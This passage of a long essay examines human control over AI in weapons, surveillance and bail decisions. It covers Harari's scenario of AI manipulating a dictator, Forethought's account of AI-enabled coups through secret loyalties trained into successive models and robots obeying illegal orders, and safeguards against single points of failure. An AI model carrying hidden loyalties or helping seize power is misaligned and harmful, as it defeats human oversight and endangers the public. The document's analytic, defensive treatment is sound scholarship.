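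A 2016 EU directive on police data forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person, unless legislation authorises them. That legislation must give the person affected at least the right to have a human intervene.

All these duties would remain in force if machines became more accurate, but what they require would change. The Protocol also requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm, so the law might favour using a machine if it would do less harm to civilians. The commander would still have the duty to verify, but could perhaps meet it by relying on a machine with a proven record. Officials have good reason to obey the present law, but legislators can amend it, and the fact that it now addresses people is a poor reason to keep it unless one of the other three reasons supports it.

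### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners now call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase is attractive partly because it is vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it using two conditions.

The first is **tracking**, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if those people would want it to hold fire when a school bus drives up, it has to do so.

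The second is **tracing**. For anything the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold him responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because he chose to drink.

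On this definition, a human in the loop is neither enough nor always necessary. The captain of the Vincennes turned the firing key himself, but the ship and its crew did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was climbing, so the tracking condition was not met. A Harpy-class munition that its operators send over an area containing only enemy radars might meet both conditions even if nobody approved its final dive. It would fail the tracking condition if the enemy put a radar on a hospital roof and the munition could not distinguish that radar from the others.

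Opacity makes the second condition the hardest to meet. Suppose a learned system that picks out armed people misses one in ten during trials. Its developers know how they trained it, and the officer who deploys it knows the trial results, but neither can predict which people it will get wrong in a city not covered by its training or trials. The drunk driver is at fault because everybody knows what alcohol does to driving, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a new model will behave in a new place. As Wood and Rebera point out, users who don't know what mistakes a system could make cannot restrict its use to avoid them.

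How serious this is depends on what "understands" means. The definition seems to require only that an officer know how often the system fails and under what conditions. It does not seem to require knowing why the system produces a given output, which nobody knows for a large neural network. An officer can meet the weaker requirement where conditions resemble the trials, as with a baggage scanner, but may not meet it when sent somewhere unlike them.

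Wood and Rebera think that people of good character and well-trained judgment can use opaque systems responsibly with minimal knowledge of how they work. This is plausible for deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but less so for spotting its errors. Intuition comes from experience, and an officer whose model is retrained every few months may have little experience with the current version.

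At a conference in Vienna in 2024, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for an explicit ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, arguing that opaque machine-learning algorithms must not control force in armed conflict. However, a system can be opaque and still fail at a steady, well-measured rate, so opacity is not quite the same as unpredictability.

### What governments have committed to

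Governments have issued many texts in favour of human control, and few of them bind anyone.

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive binds the department's staff, but it is not a statute, so a president can have it rewritten, as the June 2026 order for an update showed.

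According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase into law and define it. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, and the military would have to keep records of each system's "target selection data and logic". The data are easy enough to record, but it is hard to see what a record of a learned system's logic would contain. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. It will not become law unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

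The EU's AI Act, a binding law backed by fines, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used by police and border authorities, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities from this. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the oversight duty could apply to face-recognition software when police use it but not when an intelligence service uses the same software. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed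 the high-risk rules, including the oversight duty, to December 2027 and August 2028.

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower because it did not mention the actions that inform that decision. A government could drop any of these political pledges without breaking a treaty, and it is unclear whether anyone could verify them.

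The missing word matters because AI is already part of the work that comes before a launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as calling AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission. It warns that the speed AI adds may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. Petrov's superiors relied on a satellite that mistook sunlight for missiles, and doing so would not have broken any of these pledges about launch decisions. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

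The most recent promises by leaders are weaker still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that commitment is much more general.

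On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight. The compact is still a proposal and binds no one.

The UN talks could in principle produce a treaty, but they take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Support for some kind of control is broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners'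 count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

The members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

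The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, a critic of the process, thinks states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, because the United States and Russia can each veto a binding text when the drafting ends.

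## The case for dividing or withholding the power itself

A dictator who personally approved every arrest would keep most of these promises of human control. People who hold the third position therefore think that whether a person or a machine makes a decision matters less than whether anyone can refuse to carry it out, appeal it or correct it. If nobody can, they would divide the power among several holders or not create it at all.

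### A warning in the night

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines a dictator whose surveillance system wakes him in the night. It reports that the defence minister, who has always seemed loyal, will have him killed in the morning, and it asks for permission to strike first. The dictator will die if he ignores a correct warning, but if he acts on every warning, the system in effect chooses his ministers and he becomes its puppet. He could appoint people to check its reports, but then he would depend on them to decide which warnings to believe.

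Rulers had this problem long before computers. When the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard and used this to destroy rivals. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius learned the truth only because his sister-in-law got a letter to him by another route. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates. A ruler can at least frighten subordinates, but nobody can send an AI to the gulag, as Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out.

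Another review of the book, Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, objects that Harari credits AI with intentions it does not have. But the dilemma doesn't depend on intentions. If a system with no aims monitored 500 loyal officials and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about five of them as disloyal, and the dictator could not tell that they were innocent. Anyone able to tamper with its data could also use it as Sejanus used his position.

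Harari concludes that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to AI takeover than democracies, because in a dictatorship the AI needs to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". An AI that manipulated the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

No AI has captured a democracy or an autocracy, so this comparison rests only on how they are structured, and it is only partly convincing. Autocrats expect betrayal, and many have split their security forces so that no single force could overthrow them. They could do the same with AI by buying several systems and checking each against the others. A democracy can also be highly centralised in the areas that matter most for security. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In February 2026 President Trump told every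 federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using one company's AI, and within days the Treasury, the State Department and many others were removing it. The institutions on Harari's list can object to such an order, but mostly after officials have begun to carry it out. The number of people who have to agree before something irreversible happens is a better test than the type of regime.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

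Harari told his Romanian interviewer that the Securitate, the secret police of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not watch everyone. A future dictator could use cameras, phones and AI instead, and would need fewer people who might turn on him. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers fired on protesters in Timișoara, but within a week the army had changed sides, and a firing squad shot Ceaușescu on Christmas Day.

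*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, turns this into a general argument. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, so anyone who wants to seize power has to win over enough of them. AI that could replace them would remove that need. The paper is about systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that fight as soldiers. It describes three ways a small group might use them.

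The first is to make the machines openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority. In some cases the robots obey an illegal order that could enable a coup.

A loyalty can also be secret. The head of an AI company who has replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would build it into its successors, until some of them were running military robots that had passed every security test. (Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models with hidden aims.)

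The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack into the state's existing forces. They might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop the rest from intervening.

This argument is a problem for both earlier positions. A robot army that never misidentified a target would be more useful to coup plotters, and a coup leader who approved every shot would meet the requirement for a human in the loop. Forethought also points out that the danger remains even if developers learn to make AI do exactly what its operators want, since the operators may want a coup.

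Human refusal is an unreliable check, though. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and in June the army cleared the streets with gunfire. The ability to disobey also allows officers to overthrow a government in an ordinary coup. An army of machines that reliably put the constitution first would be safer than a human army in that respect. The argument therefore supports keeping human soldiers less than it supports deciding, before the state buys the machines, whom they must obey when the president's orders conflict with the law.

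Forethought recommends that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, forbid them to assist coups, and share access to their capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup alone. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some would be beyond any one person's power to remove, and that people in power might never consider a coup if they saw no clear opportunity for one.

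### Three safeguards borrowed from nuclear weapons

In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges works out what dividing the power would mean for an automated army. Torges explains that each level of a military turns a broad order into narrower ones, so that "take and hold this island" eventually becomes an instruction to steer one ship to certain coordinates. This works because subordinates nearly always obey, but they also have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they can see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Torges calls this independence a safety valve because it can stop a corrupt order from spreading to everyone below.

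Automation removes the humans who could refuse an order, starting at the lowest ranks. Air forces are developing drones to accompany crewed aircraft in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused. At the next level, a lead drone would take an order such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" and divide the work among a swarm, so the nearest human would be the person who gave the lead drone its order. Armies could repeat this step until only one human was left, at the top. That position would be a single point of failure, where error, capture or disloyalty would be enough to misdirect the whole force. A foreign hacker could seize it, the person holding it could stage a coup, or the machines just below could go rogue. The danger grows well before that extreme, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

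Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from them.

**Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each order carries a cryptographic proof of who sent it, the machines check that proof before they act, and engineers secure the systems that transmit the order. These measures can stop forged orders, but they would not stop an authorized commander from ordering the force to arrest the parliament.

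**Containment** limits how much of the force anyone can misdirect from one place. Suppose a single control centre directs 10,000 drones, and each year an enemy has a 1% chance of capturing it and taking control of them all. If the state divides the drones equally among twenty centres, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of losing at least one centre rises to about 18%. The average loss is still 100 drones a year, but the chance of losing half the force in one year falls below one in a trillion. That protection disappears if all twenty centres run the same software, so Torges also wants to avoid any single shared vulnerability.

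**Soundness of command** is a check on the orders themselves, including those from the top. The state can require more than one party to agree before it commits the force, or it can build machines that refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges expects militaries to adopt integrity and containment willingly, because both protect the commander's control against hackers and misaligned machines. Soundness limits the commander, so commanders often resist it, and it usually can't be adopted without their agreement. American nuclear practice fits this pattern. Weapons have coded locks, and launch crews work in pairs to confirm that an order is authentic, but the president can give that order without anyone else's approval.

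Commanders thus have the most reason to block the safeguard that matters most against a coup from the top. Torges's explanation is plausible, but the problem isn't hopeless. A legislature can impose a limit that a commander would never choose, and a president who expects to hand power to an opponent has some reason to want limits on the office.

Machines built to refuse certain orders can be deceived. A drone built to refuse an attack on parliament would have to recognize the building as the parliament, and a commander planning a coup could label it a terrorist headquarters. Human soldiers sometimes see through such lies because they know the city or have relatives there. A machine that gets its facts from the same commander who gives the orders couldn't check them, so its ability to refuse would offer little protection without an independent source of information.

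### Refusing to supply the power

Dividing a power still leaves it in existence, and officials can redirect existing powers to new ends. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a pandemic health app to stop people from travelling to a protest. Some people would therefore withhold certain powers from the state altogether. In 2026 an American company tried to withhold two uses of its own product, and this led to a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

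Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

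In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

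Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better engineering could remove that objection. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about a person and use AI to assemble them into a detailed account of his life, then do the same for everyone else. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but the objection about the law would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Only the surveillance limit is a clear case of withholding a power because of what a state could do with it.

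The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide such matters. The department did not defend the two uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department had said it did not intend to use Claude for either.

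The department also argued that it could not depend on Anthropic in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use.

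The evidence for sabotage was thin. In the district court's order, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and that the department tested each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity is what makes a supplier a threat, the same objection applies to the company that replaces Anthropic.

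Two courts then reached different results, partly because Hegseth had relied on two laws:

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law about an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
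| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, two votes to one |

The appeals court judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department could not keep using old versions for ever. On the department's motive, the majority relied on timing. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges note that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and that the department acted against it only when the negotiations failed. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from other facts. The day after the formal designation,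 Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here", an unlikely message to send to someone he suspected of sabotage.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning raises the most important issue in the case for anyone who wants suppliers to be able to refuse. Lin and the department agreed that the department could choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Suppliers can still refuse if they lose only that contract, but few will if they also lose their other customers in the defence industry.

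Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

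### Is divided authority too slow?

Requiring several people to agree could delay a state's response until after missiles land, which is a serious objection for a few decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that leaders who plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide, while in other scenarios they may have days or weeks. Decisions to put a population under surveillance or to send robots into a capital city are rarely so urgent. A state could let one officer, or a machine like the Phalanx gun, shoot down incoming missiles and still require several parties to agree before it attacks anyone.

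Besides causing delay, requiring two officials to approve an attack makes them more likely to block a justified one. Suppose each official alone would approve one wrongful order in ten and block one justified order in twenty. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals lets through only one wrongful order in a hundred but blocks almost one justified order in ten. The second approval works like a higher alarm threshold, and it makes sense where a wrongful attack would be much worse than a missed opportunity. It achieves little if the second official owes his job to the first, or if both rely on the same AI's summary of the facts.

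Checks that operate after the event can also be too slow to protect anyone. Anthropic went to the appeals court in March. In April the judges declined to suspend its exclusion because they were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, and they did not rule until late September. A company can survive a six-month wait, but a coup might abolish the court before it could rule.

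### Who gave the supplier a veto?

Nobody elected Amodei, and if his company may refuse to help with surveillance because of its values, another may refuse to help defend an ally because of its investments. Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that becomes essential to the military and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

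Soldiers, like AI companies, have no electoral mandate, and few people think this obliges them to obey every order. But each of an army's many thousands of soldiers can withhold only a little cooperation, while a single executive can order a leading AI company to withhold a great deal. That makes the company a possible single point of failure too. Forethought regards the leaders of AI projects as the most likely source of secret loyalties, so it would be strange to rely on them as the main protection against abuse by the state.

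The objection is weaker when the supplier can only refuse. Anthropic could not direct an operation or stop one that was under way, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Because the government could get similar capabilities elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal was easier to defend but much less effective. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, its refusal would have kept the power from the state, but a private company would have been settling national policy.

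A legislature has a mandate that a company lacks, and it can bind every supplier and agency at once. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search government and commercial databases for signs of terrorism. Journalists later reported that several of its projects had continued at intelligence agencies under other names. So even a legislature can withhold a power only if someone independent can check whether the agencies have complied.

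## Who makes fewer mistakes?

A state that wants to delegate security decisions wherever AI makes fewer mistakes than people has to count the mistakes of both, but many mistakes in security work leave no evidence. Suppose police detain a man they suspect of planning an attack, and no attack happens. They may have prevented one, or he may never have planned one. If they leave him alone and no attack happens, they still can't be sure he was harmless, because he may have lost his nerve or be waiting. Similarly, officials who avoid war for decades may have judged every crisis well or been lucky.

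Much of the evidence comparing officials with machines comes from American bail decisions, because that is where researchers have made the most progress with this problem.

### The selective labels problem

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The main risks of release are that he will miss his court date or commit another crime. Courts can record these outcomes only for defendants who are released, so nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done.

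Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and jails 200, and 120 of those released miss court or are arrested again. Suppose an algorithm would also have released 800, but would have jailed 100 of the people the judge released and released 100 of the people the judge jailed. According to the records, 40 of the 100 it would have jailed missed court or were arrested again, so it would have prevented those 40 cases. But there are no such records for the 100 it would have released, because the judge kept them in jail. Anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court or been arrested again, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 80 to 180, and we can't tell from the records whether it would have done better than the judge's 120.

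In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is also widespread outside criminal justice, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

Researchers can overestimate the algorithm's performance if they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed someone because of something missing from the record, such as a threat to a witness, so the jailed defendants may be more dangerous than their records suggest. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify. Researchers can still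 rely on weaker assumptions by comparing judges who receive similar cases by chance or by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the algorithm's advice.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known early comparison. It used records of about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. Some judges were much more lenient than others with similar cases. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour after release was on record. An algorithm then chose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge. In simulations, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. Judges had released almost half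 of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

That algorithm never advised anyone, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who did receive an algorithm's recommendations. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. Judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

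A judge may override an algorithm because she is willing to accept more risk than its designers were. This difference in values doesn't make her better or worse at predicting what defendants will do. To measure predictive skill alone, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as she did.

The study estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. In an invented example, a judge who releases 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score might see 12% of those released get into trouble, and a judge who releases 90% might see 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 14%, which is an estimate for the whole group, including those whom real judges jailed. This extrapolation is fairly short in this city because many judges released most of the defendants at most scores. The result depends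 heavily on the method. With only best-case and worst-case guesses about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

With the better method, the estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by deciding at random when to override.

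The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to unrelated news. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, shows that after weaker judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges' rate had no similar drop.

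A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm could not reliably identify them, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Even if it knew that about six of its 62 judges improve on the algorithm's decisions, it might not know which ones.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran field trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The score is based on a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, and a local formula turns it into a recommendation. Each trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation.

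Randomising solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Nobody knows how many would offend if released, but random assignment should make the number about the same in both groups. Judges without the score release 750 people, of whom 150 offend. Judges with the score also release 750, of whom 130 offend. The judges with the score must have set bail for about 20 more people who would have offended, and about 20 fewer who would not have. A researcher can work this out without knowing what any particular jailed person would have done.

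In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, and found no such improvement. Seeing the score made judges agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but they made about as many mistakes as without it. The team also estimated that following the score alone would have meant setting bail needlessly more often than the judges did, with no clear reduction in misses. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, performed similarly.

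Those estimates leave some room for doubt. The score was clearly worse only if needless bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, although the score was not clearly better at any ratio the team tried. The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

In June 2026 a related team published *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. There, the judges and the score disagreed in the opposite direction. The Wisconsin figures below come from an earlier version of the Dane County paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. All figures are shares of all cases in the group.

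| | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge harsher than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The same tool was harsher than the judges in one state and far more lenient than the judges in another. The local formula and the judges may each explain part of the difference. An agency therefore can't take an error rate from one place and assume that the software will beat its own officials by the same margin.

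It is also hard to tell from the Utah data who was right. When judges had not seen the score and set bail when it recommended release, 14.0% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% when both the judge and the score favored release. This suggests the judges had noticed some real risk. But bail itself may have affected what the defendants did, since someone who can't pay stays in jail, where he can't commit a burglary but may lose his job.

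For this reason Imai and colleagues object to the way courts use risk scores in general. A risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would offend either way. Bail would prevent a crime by some of the others and provoke one by the rest. Two people can have the same score even though bail would stop one from offending and lead the other to offend. The distinction matters at least as much for preventive detention, where a state justifies locking someone up by the attack it expects to prevent.

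### Why the bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, but the Wisconsin trial points the other way. A difference in what the studies tested helps reconcile the results. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested how well it ranked people by risk. The Wisconsin team tested the recommendations as they stood, including a threshold harsher than the judges'. A score can rank people well and still produce too many false alarms because officials have set its threshold badly, and a bad threshold is much easier to fix than poor prediction.

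The information available to judges may also matter. The mid-Atlantic judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A person given much the same information as the algorithm has little to add. The Wisconsin judges, by contrast, decided at a hearing. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, but it fits the argument that people are most useful when they have information the algorithm lacks.

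Some decisions that we call discretionary may already follow a simple rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, who could accurately reproduce British bail decisions with a short series of yes-or-no questions. It also reports that military officers trained to use such shortcuts decided as accurately as officers trained in more complex methods. These findings modestly favour officials, since a simple rule can be a good one, but they weaken the claim that officials weigh every case individually.

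Officials also respond to incentives that have little to do with accuracy, so their error rates depend partly on who will be blamed for a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that advice changes how much a judge risks by making a decision. If a release goes wrong, the judge can point to the recommendation.

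### Looking for something that is almost never there

Bail defendants are often rearrested, as a quarter of them were in Wisconsin. By contrast, a baggage screener or radar operator may work for months without seeing a real threat, and people are bad at jobs where they have to watch for something so rare.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in ten contained one, they missed 16%, and at one in a hundred they missed 30%. The tools were no better hidden when they were rare, but the volunteers had learned that the answer was nearly always "no", so they gave up sooner and, in effect, raised their threshold for saying "yes" without deciding to.

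Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were slips by people in the habit of pressing "no", rather than failures to see the target. They found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even with a chance to correct, and in 2013 they reported it in newly trained airport screeners. Airports partly counter it by projecting fake weapons into real X-ray images, so screeners see more targets.

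This effect is one of the best arguments for having a machine do the watching. A bored person may raise the threshold for flagging a weapon by the end of a quiet shift, but software with a fixed threshold won't. The software may still miss weapons that look unlike its training examples, and we can't infer from the effect how often that happens.

The rare-target effect also makes it easy to run a misleading test. If an agency tests its screeners on images half of which contain a weapon, it may measure a miss rate of 7% when the rate at work is closer to 30%. A machine that misses 15% would then do worse than the screeners in the test, even though it would miss about half as many weapons as they do at work. A fair trial needs targets to be about as rare as they are in practice, which makes it slow and expensive. At one weapon per thousand bags, screeners would have to check 100,000 bags to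 be tested on 100 weapons.

### Does a pair beat the better partner?

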